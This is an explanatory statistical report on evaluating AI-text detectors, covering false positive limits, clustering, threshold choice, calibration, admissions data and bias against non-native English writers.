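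Epoch AI generated its AI sample with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read five real passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject of its own choosing. Epoch AI then reduced the piece's topic to a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave it to the same model without mentioning style. With 99 authors and three models, this produced 297 style imitations and 297 plain-prompt passages. The researchers removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on formatting, and scored all passages at each detector's default setting.

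| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (11 May 2026) | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Style-imitating AI missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations of blogs missed | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitations of fiction missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
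| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Pangram caught every scientific passage that language models wrote from a plain prompt, but missed a quarter of those written in imitation of scientists. Both conditions used the same detector, threshold and three language models, with matched topics, so the difference comes from how hard the cases were. Gemini's imitations were the hardest to detect: Pangram missed 16 of 33 and GPTZero missed 12. With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval for Pangram's 48% miss rate runs from roughly 32% to 65%.

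Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses because no passage was part human and part AI. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Both rates would still be much higher than those for plainly prompted text.

Pangram's average sensitivity for AI-written science therefore depends on the mix of cases. At these rates, if 80 of 100 AI-written papers came from plain prompts and 20 from imitation, Pangram would miss 5, giving a sensitivity of 95%. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss 20, giving a sensitivity of 80%. A journal that looked only at the plain-prompt figures would expect Pangram to catch every AI-written paper.

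The meaning of a negative result also changes. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for variation that also alters the likelihood ratios, and therefore the probability after the test that a patient is ill. On scientific writing, Pangram missed none of the AI text produced with plain prompts, so its likelihood ratio for "not flagged" was 0. With imitations the ratio was about 0.25, so a negative result was weak evidence that a person wrote the paper.

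A case-control sample can't supply the positive predictive value either, because the researchers chose how many texts of each kind to include. Originality.ai flagged 296 of the 297 plainly prompted AI passages and 19 of the 495 human ones, so AI wrote 94% of the passages it flagged. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, that share would fall to 74% at the same error rates. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* attributes this problem to drawing cases and controls from a population of unknown size. In a nested design, researchers draw both from one group of known size and can then weight the results to represent the whole group. A school that checks all its flagged essays and a random tenth of the others can weight its results in the same way.

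### What zero errors can establish

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but their real false positive rates need not be zero. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags a proportion p of human passages and that the passages are independent. The chance of seeing no flags among n passages is

(1 − p)^n

The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms shows that p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Doctors call this the rule of three and use it when, for example, no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

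For 495 passages the limit is 3/495, or about 0.6%. If the real rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce no false positives less than one time in twenty. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives 0.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. If the passages are independent, Epoch AI's result therefore rules out a false positive rate of several percent on writing of this kind, but it doesn't distinguish a rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 100,000. It also doesn't show whether Pangram or GPTZero has the lower false positive rate.

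### Five passages by the same author

Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent. If a writer's prose resembles a chatbot's, a detector may well flag all five of that writer's passages, and if it clears one, it will probably clear the rest. In the extreme case, where all of a writer's passages always get the same result, the effective sample size is 99 writers rather than 495 passages, and zero errors in 99 is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

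Between the extremes, statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the amount of information in a sample. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, gives the usual formula, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of passages per author, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on passages by the same author. The effective sample size is the total number of passages divided by the design effect.

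| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit for zero errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 495 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 248 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 165 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 99 | 3.0% |

A study with no errors can't show which row applies, because every verdict is the same. The usual correction, recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), is to use clustered standard errors, which act as a "sliding scale" between treating each item as separate and treating each cluster as one observation. But when all the scores are identical, this standard error is zero, which would imply that the false positive rate is known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals in small evaluations and models the variation between clusters explicitly. When there are no errors, any such model needs information about ρ from outside the study. In the web pages that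 Visokay and colleagues sampled, false positives clustered by site, which suggests that ρ is above zero.

Clustering also matters for Originality.ai. Sixteen of its 19 false positives were in fiction, where its false positive rate was 10%. All 19 could come from different authors, or from as few as six, and the remedy would differ. Clustering may also affect the miss rates Epoch AI reports, although Epoch AI says it doesn't because each AI passage is a separate generation. Three models imitated each author from the same examples, and some authors are probably easier to imitate than others.

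### Ten articles

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, ran a much smaller test. Its *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) reports the scores that five detectors gave to ten of the Guild's own articles, all published in 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article 0% AI. Originality.ai gave eight articles 0% and the other two 1%, while Grammarly gave eight 0% and the other two 7% and 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with four articles above 50%. Sidekicker.ai scored all ten between 71% and 100%.

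The Guild concluded that Pangram and Originality.ai were the most reliable of the five detectors. They had the best results on these articles, but ten articles are too few to show that a detector is safe. Zero errors in ten is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26% by exact calculation. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is inaccurate for samples this small.) If Originality.ai's real rate were the 3.8% that Epoch AI measured, it would still make no errors on ten independent articles about two times in three, so the two tests don't conflict. The ten articles also came from one organization and share its house style, so they may contain less information than ten unrelated texts.

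Small samples are much better at exposing a bad detector than at confirming a good one. If a score above 50% counts as a flag, Sidekicker.ai wrongly flagged all ten articles. The same calculation in reverse gives a false positive rate of at least 74% on similar articles, so no larger study is needed to decide against using it on them.

### How many texts a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs

Companies claim much lower false positive rates than tests of this size can confirm. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, put Pangram's rate at about 1 in 10,000. To bring the upper 95% limit, 3/n, down to that rate, an evaluator would need to test 30,000 independent human-written texts and find no false positives. Each false positive raises the number of texts required.

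| Claimed false positive rate | Texts needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.0041% (claimed for Pangram 4) | 73,000 | 116,000 | 154,000 |

A detector may fail the test even if the claim about it is true. If its real rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it will wrongly flag three of the 30,000 texts on average. If its real rate is 1 in 24,000, it has only about a 29% chance of making no errors on the 30,000 texts. Evaluators who want a good chance of confirming a true claim therefore need a larger sample. If they take five texts from each author and the correlation is 0.25, they have to double that larger sample.

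Each kind of writing needs a large enough sample of its own. The *Pangram 3.3* model card (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.02% on 62,971 English academic texts, or about 13 flags, which is a precise estimate. But its rate of 0.17% for academic writing put through Google Translate comes from a single flag in only 600 texts, and the real rate could be as high as about 0.8%. The card also reports a rate of 0.00% for speeches, but with a sample of 1,058, the real rate could be almost 0.3%.

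The best outside check on a very low false positive rate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who paid to run Pangram 4 on 20,100 of their web pages from before 2022. It flagged two, counting "mixed" verdicts as flags, or about 1 in 10,000 (95% confidence interval: 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800). That interval includes the company's own figure of 0.0041%, about 1 in 24,000, but also includes rates several times higher.

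### Training data and tests by vendors

Pangram's own test sets are easily large enough. Emi describes collections of 10,000 to 10 million pre-ChatGPT texts that the company keeps out of training. But a large set can still give misleading results if it comes from the same source as the training data. When the company first trained a detector on Wikipedia articles, the detector did very well on the articles held back for testing and badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human articles in the original dataset had oddly formatted pronunciation guides, and the detector had learned to detect them. The held-back articles had the same quirk, so testing more of them would not have exposed the problem.

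Visokay and colleagues found that testing a detector on text from the same source as its training data can inflate its measured sensitivity. The open Pangram model had trained on one part of a collection called EditLens, and its sensitivity on the part reserved for testing was close to perfect. Its overall sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text was 89.9% with those results and 72.5% without them. The researchers excluded them because the higher figure would have led them to underestimate the share of AI text on the web by roughly 20%. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly advise developing a medical test on one cohort and evaluating it on another.

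Outsiders usually don't know what data a commercial detector was trained on. The writers in Epoch AI's sample are well known and their passages were already online, as were the Authors Guild's articles, so either set could overlap with a company's training data. Publishing a test set creates the same risk for later versions of a detector. Masrour and colleagues warn against trusting public benchmarks as a current measure, because developers can "trivially" train on them. They also distinguish between texts in the same datasets as the training data and texts from new sources, but their table of false positive rates doesn't show which are which.

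Companies also choose which results to report together. In its abstract, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an AUC of 0.9916 and reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.3396% of AI texts. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts at that false positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.9965 on the same texts. The three numbers therefore can't all describe the same scores on the same sample, and a reader needs to know which texts each one came from.

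Some vendors' comparisons use too few texts to show much. Pangram's *AI Detector Accuracy Comparison [2026]* reports perfect scores for Pangram's own product on nine AI texts and three human ones. Zero errors on three human texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 63%. Vendors' tests of rival detectors also call for caution. Emi reports that Pangram measured GPTZero's false positive rate at 2.01%, twice the rate GPTZero claimed, on about a thousand texts that Pangram had selected.

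A financial connection doesn't by itself make a result wrong. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its detector, which they used for their main analysis, but they published figures showing that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer applicants than GPTZero did. They could check both detectors against old applications that neither company had chosen.

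## Where the threshold is set and what unit is judged

Epoch AI ran each detector at its default setting, so its error rates apply to one threshold per product. A stricter or looser threshold would have given different rates for the same software and passages. The rates also depend on whether evaluators count essays or students. A detector that wrongly flags one in a hundred human-written essays will wrongly flag many more than one in a hundred honest students over a whole degree.

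### Trading misses for false accusations

Suppose the detector in the class with 100 AI essays and 900 student essays scores each essay from 0 to 100, and that a threshold of 80 produced the original 90 correct flags and 9 false ones. The teacher could have chosen a different threshold.

| Threshold | AI essays caught | AI essays missed | Students wrongly flagged | Sensitivity minus false positive rate |
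|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 80 | 20 | 3 | 79.7 points |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 89 points |
| 50 | 97 | 3 | 45 | 92 points |
| 30 | 99 | 1 | 90 | 89 points |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 catches 10 more AI essays and wrongly flags 6 more students. Lowering it to 50 catches another 7 AI essays and wrongly flags another 36 students, and lowering it to 30 catches another 2 and wrongly flags another 45. Each step catches fewer additional AI essays and wrongly flags more additional students because most AI essays have very high scores, while more student essays fall in the lower ranges. Each threshold gives one point on the detector's ROC curve.

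The AUC averages a detector's sensitivity over the whole ROC curve, including thresholds no school would use, so the detector with the higher AUC can be the worse choice at the threshold a school would use.

| | Order of essays, from highest score to lowest | AUC | AI caught at 1% false positives | AI caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2 AI, 5 human, 8 AI, 95 human | 0.96 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
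| Detector B | 8 AI, 50 human, 2 AI, 50 human | 0.90 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In a test set with 1,000 possible pairs of one AI essay and one human essay, detector A ranks the AI essay higher in 960 pairs and detector B in 900. But a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows only one human essay to be flagged, and at that limit A catches a quarter as many AI essays as B. For this reason, Tufts, Zhao and Li argue in *An Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors Across Multiple Domains and Models* for reporting sensitivity at a stated false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors they tested had sensitivity as low as 0% in some settings.

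### Youden's index and the cost of each error

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently, sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The index, shown in the last column of the first table, is highest at a threshold of 50, where the detector wrongly flags 45 students.

Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half the group has the condition, because the index compares two rates with different denominators. In the class, one missed AI essay lowers sensitivity by a full point, but it takes nine wrongly flagged students to raise the false positive rate by a point. The index therefore gives a miss nine times the weight of a false accusation, and few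 schools would agree with that. If the two errors mattered equally, the teacher would choose the threshold with the fewest total errors. That threshold is 80, with 19 errors, compared with 23 at 95 and 48 at 50.

Costs can enter the choice directly. Let P be the prevalence, C_miss the cost of missing an AI essay and C_false the cost of wrongly flagging a student. The expected cost per essay is

P × (1 − sensitivity) × C_miss + (1 − P) × false positive rate × C_false

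Lowering the threshold a little reduces the total cost only if

(gain in sensitivity) / (rise in false positive rate) > (1 − P)/P × C_false/C_miss

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. In the class, (1 − P)/P is 9. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the slope has to exceed 90 to justify lowering the threshold. Lowering it from 95 to 80 adds 10 points of sensitivity and 0.67 points to the false positive rate, a slope of 15, so the teacher should stay at 95 or go higher. If the two errors are equally bad, the slope only has to exceed 9, and lowering the threshold to 80 is worthwhile.

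Smits still considers the index suitable for screening for a rare disease, where a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, describes its flags in similar terms. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* quotes Turnitin's vice-president of AI, who wants a flag to start a conversation between teacher and student. But Turnitin has chosen a strict setting. It does not report AI scores below 20%, aims for a false positive rate under 1%, and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result.

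### Four detectors on 1,992 passages

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured how much the threshold matters for real products. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage. The detectors were Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open model, RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained to recognize GPT-2 text.

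The companies' interfaces return a score but not the threshold the company uses, so Jabarian and Imas could not test the default thresholds. They first applied the same series of thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, to every detector.

| | False positives at 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | AI passages missed at 0.5 (range over the four AI models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
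| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 97.7% | 95.0% | 89.9% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa misses few AI texts only because it flags nearly everything. Originality.ai's 37.3% miss rate for Claude Opus 4 is more informative. The detector separated Opus 4's novel excerpts from human ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. The AI excerpts often had low scores, but the human ones scored even lower. With a threshold of 0.0032 for novels, Originality.ai missed 0.2% of Opus 4's excerpts and wrongly flagged 0.25% of the human ones.

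The same threshold can produce very different false positive rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports results for open detectors on a public benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars flagged no human texts, while GLTR flagged 99.3% of them. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced GLTR's rate to 0.05%.

Jabarian and Imas then fitted a separate threshold for each detector and genre by maximizing Youden's index. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.0021 for restaurant reviews to 1.0000 for novels. In each detector's worst genre, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.75% of human passages, Originality.ai 2.2%, GPTZero 2.4% and RoBERTa 78%. The highest miss rates for any combination of genre and AI model were 2% for Pangram, 4.5% for Originality.ai, 7% for GPTZero and 51% for RoBERTa.

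These figures probably make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the thresholds were chosen on the same passages used to test them. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that choosing the best cut-off from a sample overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 patients and 1.8 with 1,000. This bias should be smaller for a detector that separates the two groups almost completely, since there is less room for overstatement.

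Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram then missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, and Originality.ai at most 21%. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

### Choosing the tolerated error first

Because scores are not comparable, Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution start from the false positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap. Each detector then gets whatever threshold meets the cap, and the institution compares how much AI text each one misses. Jabarian and Imas report these miss rates across the four AI models:

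| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% | 99.5–99.8% |

Pangram does well at every false positive cap, but which of the other two commercial detectors does better depends on the cap. At 0.5%, GPTZero is useless. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.71% as the threshold changed, which means about 14 human passages scored above 0.9, and no available threshold excluded them while still catching AI text. A 1% cap allows those 14 errors, and GPTZero then misses less AI text than Originality.ai for three of the four AI models, even though Originality.ai's AUC equalled or exceeded GPTZero's in 23 of the 24 combinations of genre and AI model. Originality.ai misses more partly because one threshold had to serve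 every genre, and it gave AI-written novels much lower scores than AI-written résumés.

Rounding may explain why GPTZero could not be tuned. *SnapJudge* (2026), which describes a detector for mathematical papers, points out that very strict thresholds fall in a range where probabilities stored with limited precision become indistinguishable. The detector therefore applies its threshold to the network's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities.

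The 0.01% row should be read with caution, because one false flag among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, which is what Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa actually had under that cap. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas, uses a sounder procedure. For a 1% target, it sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of 80,000 human-written documents exceed, and it keeps these documents separate from those used to select the model. It requires at least about 25 expected false positives for any threshold, so its strictest target is 0.03%. The rate may still not hold for other kinds of writing, so *IdeaLens* measures it again on each new test set.

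Jabarian and Imas expect their ranking to change as detectors and AI models change, and they recommend regular public audits similar to bank stress tests. Their argument for starting from a tolerated error rate doesn't depend on the ranking.

### Shorter texts need their own thresholds

A threshold that suits an essay may not suit a paragraph. Many detectors average a statistic over all the tokens in a text, and an average over few tokens varies more. More short human texts therefore land above the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for a threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens and used on texts of n tokens:

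false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 2.33 for an intended rate of 1%. The rate rises to 5.0% at half the original length and to 12.2% at a quarter.

The formula assumes that the average score of human texts is the same at every length. This was true for Binoculars, which wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages when its threshold was set to give 5% false positives on 200-token passages. For a detector based on average log-likelihood, short human passages had lower scores, and the false positive rate at 10 tokens fell to 1.0%. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false positive rate at 5%, but it could not make up for the lack of evidence in short passages. Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict at lengths where it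 would catch too few AI passages.

Commercial detectors do better on short texts. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 0–2.5% for Pangram and 0–3.3% for GPTZero, depending on genre. Pangram missed at most 7% of AI passages in every genre except news, where it missed up to 22%, and GPTZero missed up to 44%. The news rates are all multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from nine passages per AI model. Originality.ai returned no score for some short texts, and Jabarian and Imas left it out. One of the short AI passages they print is a chatbot's refusal to write what the prompt asked for, which is presumably easier to detect than a real attempt.

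Some detectors judge single sentences as well as whole documents. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin puts its own false positive rate for sentences at 4%. At that rate, a 50-sentence essay by an honest student would have two wrongly highlighted sentences on average. If the errors were independent, 87% of such essays would contain at least one.

### From essays to applicants

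The admissions study by Isley and colleagues shows the same effect when the unit is a person. It covers 7,462 applications to a public policy program from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The years 2020 to 2022 serve as controls. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so few if any applicants that year could have used it.

GPTZero adds a confidence level to each verdict, and Pangram does not. An applicant counts as flagged if at least one essay is.

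| False positives before ChatGPT | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence: essays | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The same: applicants | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence: essays | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| The same: applicants | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI": essays | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same: applicants | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed": essays | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
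| The same: applicants | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts as positive works like lowering the threshold. It would make sense under a rule against any AI use, but in 2022 it would have flagged about one in eight honest applicants. Isley and colleagues chose the label by its applicant-level error rate because they wanted to draw conclusions about applicants. Only Pangram's "AI" label and GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label had average error rates below 1%.

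The verdicts also depended on what text the detector was given. Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and copies of the essay questions before the final analysis. This changed 1,015 labels (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

Under GPTZero's strict label, the share of flagged applicants rose from 21.8% in 2023 to 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. Under Pangram's "AI" label, the shares were 17.4%, 35.3% and 45.9%. Essays improved over the same period, especially in grammar, style and clarity, but flagged applicants were less likely to be admitted. After adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimate that each flagged essay in 2023 and 2024 lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. The admissions office did not use a detector. In an experiment, its staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written,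 which may explain the penalty, although unmeasured differences between applicants could also contribute.

### Forty assignments

A student who submits 40 assignments faces the same problem on a larger scale. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) calculates a 50.5% chance of at least one false positive across 70 human-written essays when the false positive rate is 1% per essay. To keep that chance at 1% over 40 assignments, a university would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,000 per essay.

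Errors on one student's essays are unlikely to be fully independent, because writers carry habits of style from one essay to the next. The same is true of the five passages per author in Epoch AI's test. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) therefore gives each student a separate false positive rate and treats the published rate as an average of these. Suppose that 2% of honest students write in a way that gets half their essays flagged, and the rest are never flagged. The average is still 1%, and 1,000 honest students with 40 assignments each still receive about 400 false flags. But about 20 students receive all of them, roughly 20 each, whereas independent errors would spread them over about 330 students.

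Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of students ever accused, but make repeated flags much weaker evidence. An honest student flagged once has a 1% chance of being flagged on the next essay if errors are independent, compared with 50% in the example with correlated errors. A panel that treats a second flag as independent confirmation could repeatedly convict an honest student for the same writing habits.

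The admissions essays allow a rough check on how strong the correlation is. In 2020, Pangram's looser label wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays. If errors were independent across five essays, 6.8% of applicants would have at least one false flag, compared with 1.4% if errors were completely correlated. The actual figure was 6.3%. In 2022, it was 11.9%, compared with 13.2% expected under independence. Errors were therefore close to independent in this group, though a few applicants with a high personal error rate might not show up in these figures. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of essays. If those flags were independent, 82% of applicants would have had at least one, but only 56% did. Real AI use seems to cluster by person much more than these detectors' errors did.

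Garland also shows that if no student may face a false positive rate above α, a detector's sensitivity cannot exceed α + δ, where δ is the total variation distance between AI text and that of the student whose writing is closest to it. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured δ for a real student body. The limit does show that a detector with a low average false positive rate can still have a high rate for some student.

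### Two detectors

A university can also run two detectors and act only when both flag an essay, or act when at least one does. Suppose each has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent.

| | AI essays caught, of 100 | Students wrongly flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 9 |
| Both must flag | 81 | 0.09 |
| Either may flag | 99 | 18 |

Requiring agreement is worthwhile mainly if the two detectors make different mistakes on human text. With a correlation of 0.25 between their false positives, the rule would wrongly flag about 2.3 students in the class, roughly 26 times as many as with independent errors. Correlated misses weaken the "either" rule, which at 0.25 would catch about 97 AI essays in the class instead of 99. Two tools from the same developer may share many of their errors. Visokay and colleagues used the commercial Pangram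 4 only to check error rates, not as an additional detector, because its errors were too correlated with those of the open Pangram model.

Tests on images show the same trade-off. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) ran three detectors on 4,000 images. The false positive rate was 20.7% when a flag from any one detector was enough, 1.7% when two had to agree, and zero when all three did. On a smaller set, the two most dissimilar detectors never both flagged a real image, but they both flagged only 15 of 200 AI images.

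Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging a passage is in effect a stricter threshold, so the fair comparison is with one good detector at a stricter setting. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram alone still caught about 98–99% of AI passages when it wrongly flagged one in 1,992 human passages.

### Why a score of 90% is not a 90% probability

A detector's score is calibrated if, for example, AI wrote 90% of the texts that score 90%. A detector can rank texts almost perfectly without being calibrated. Pangram's best threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.0021. If its score had been a calibrated probability, that threshold would have flagged reviews with as much as a 99.8% chance of being human.

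Calibration also depends on the share of texts that AI wrote. Schnell notes that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not be calibrated in a classroom. In Jabarian and Imas's test of GPTZero, about 98.6% of AI passages and 0.71% of human ones scored above 0.9, so such a score has a likelihood ratio of about 139. If AI wrote half the texts in a collection, a text with that score has a 99% chance of being AI-written. The chance is 94% if AI wrote one text in ten, and 58% if it wrote one in a hundred.

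This matters for setting thresholds because a true probability would make the choice simple. If p is the probability that AI wrote an essay, flagging it is worthwhile when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false, or

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the teacher should flag an essay only when the probability that it is AI-written is above 91%. This reasoning doesn't justify flagging scores above 91 if the detector's scores are uncalibrated, so the teacher then has to set the threshold using error rates measured on similar essays.

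## False positives on non-native writers and other groups

If a detector wrongly flags writers with a particular first language or disability more often than others, that group faces a greater risk of false accusation. Most of the evidence concerns people who write English as a second language, and the debate began with an experiment in March 2023.

### Ninety-one essays by learners of English

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI, on two sets of human writing. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, all from 2020 or earlier and written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the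 American ones. These figures come from the preprint, and the version in the journal *Patterns* gives 61.3% for the TOEFL essays.

The study's 97.8% figure, which is often misquoted, is the share of TOEFL essays (89 of 91) that at least one of the seven detectors flagged. MultiLingual's *The false promise of generative AI detectors* and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) both report it as the rate of a single detector. The journal's wording, quoted in Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*, is easy to misread: "at least one detector flagged 97.8% of TOEFL essays as AI-generated". The average false-positive rate for a single detector on these essays was about 61%.

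All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays (19.8% of the total). If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. Their errors overlapped, so a teacher who checked a flag against a second detector would often have received false confirmation.

### Predictable wording

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity. Learners with a limited vocabulary tend to write text with low perplexity, which many early detectors treated as a sign of AI. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

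To test the explanation, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. They then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The fall in flags on the TOEFL essays is better evidence than the rise on the American essays. ChatGPT had reworded the TOEFL essays, which should have made a good detector more likely to flag them, yet most of the flags disappeared. The rise has two possible causes, because ChatGPT both simplified the words and left its own wording in the text. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that the study counted essays as human after a chatbot had altered them. Under a rule against any AI use, the 11.8% would be a very low sensitivity. The objection doesn't affect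 the 61.2%, which comes from the unaltered essays.

### Language, age and the kind of essay

The two groups of writers differed in more than first language. One group was preparing for an English exam, and the other consisted of American schoolchildren writing on different topics. Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, says that all 91 TOEFL essays were under 150 words. Any of these differences could affect a detector's score. The TOEFL essays also came from a single Chinese website, so they cannot represent learners of English in general.

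Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 1,574 accepted papers from a machine learning conference with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based outside English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for review ratings. But the analysis measured only perplexity, not whether detectors flagged the abstracts, and where authors work is an unreliable guide to their first language. Du and Koga (2025) raise this objection to a similar study in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, noting that many authors at American institutions grew up elsewhere.

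*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticizes the wider literature for looking for unfairness only in attributes of the writer, such as dialect or language status. A gap between groups may instead come from the conditions under which each group writes. If learners mostly write short timed essays and native speakers mostly write long ones at home, a detector that does badly on short timed essays will appear to discriminate by language. Learners would still be falsely flagged more often, but the remedy would be a minimum text length rather than more learner essays in the training data.

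*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* argues against using detectors to judge students, but in 2023 it concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say they were biased against non-native writers. It did find the perplexity explanation for such a bias plausible.

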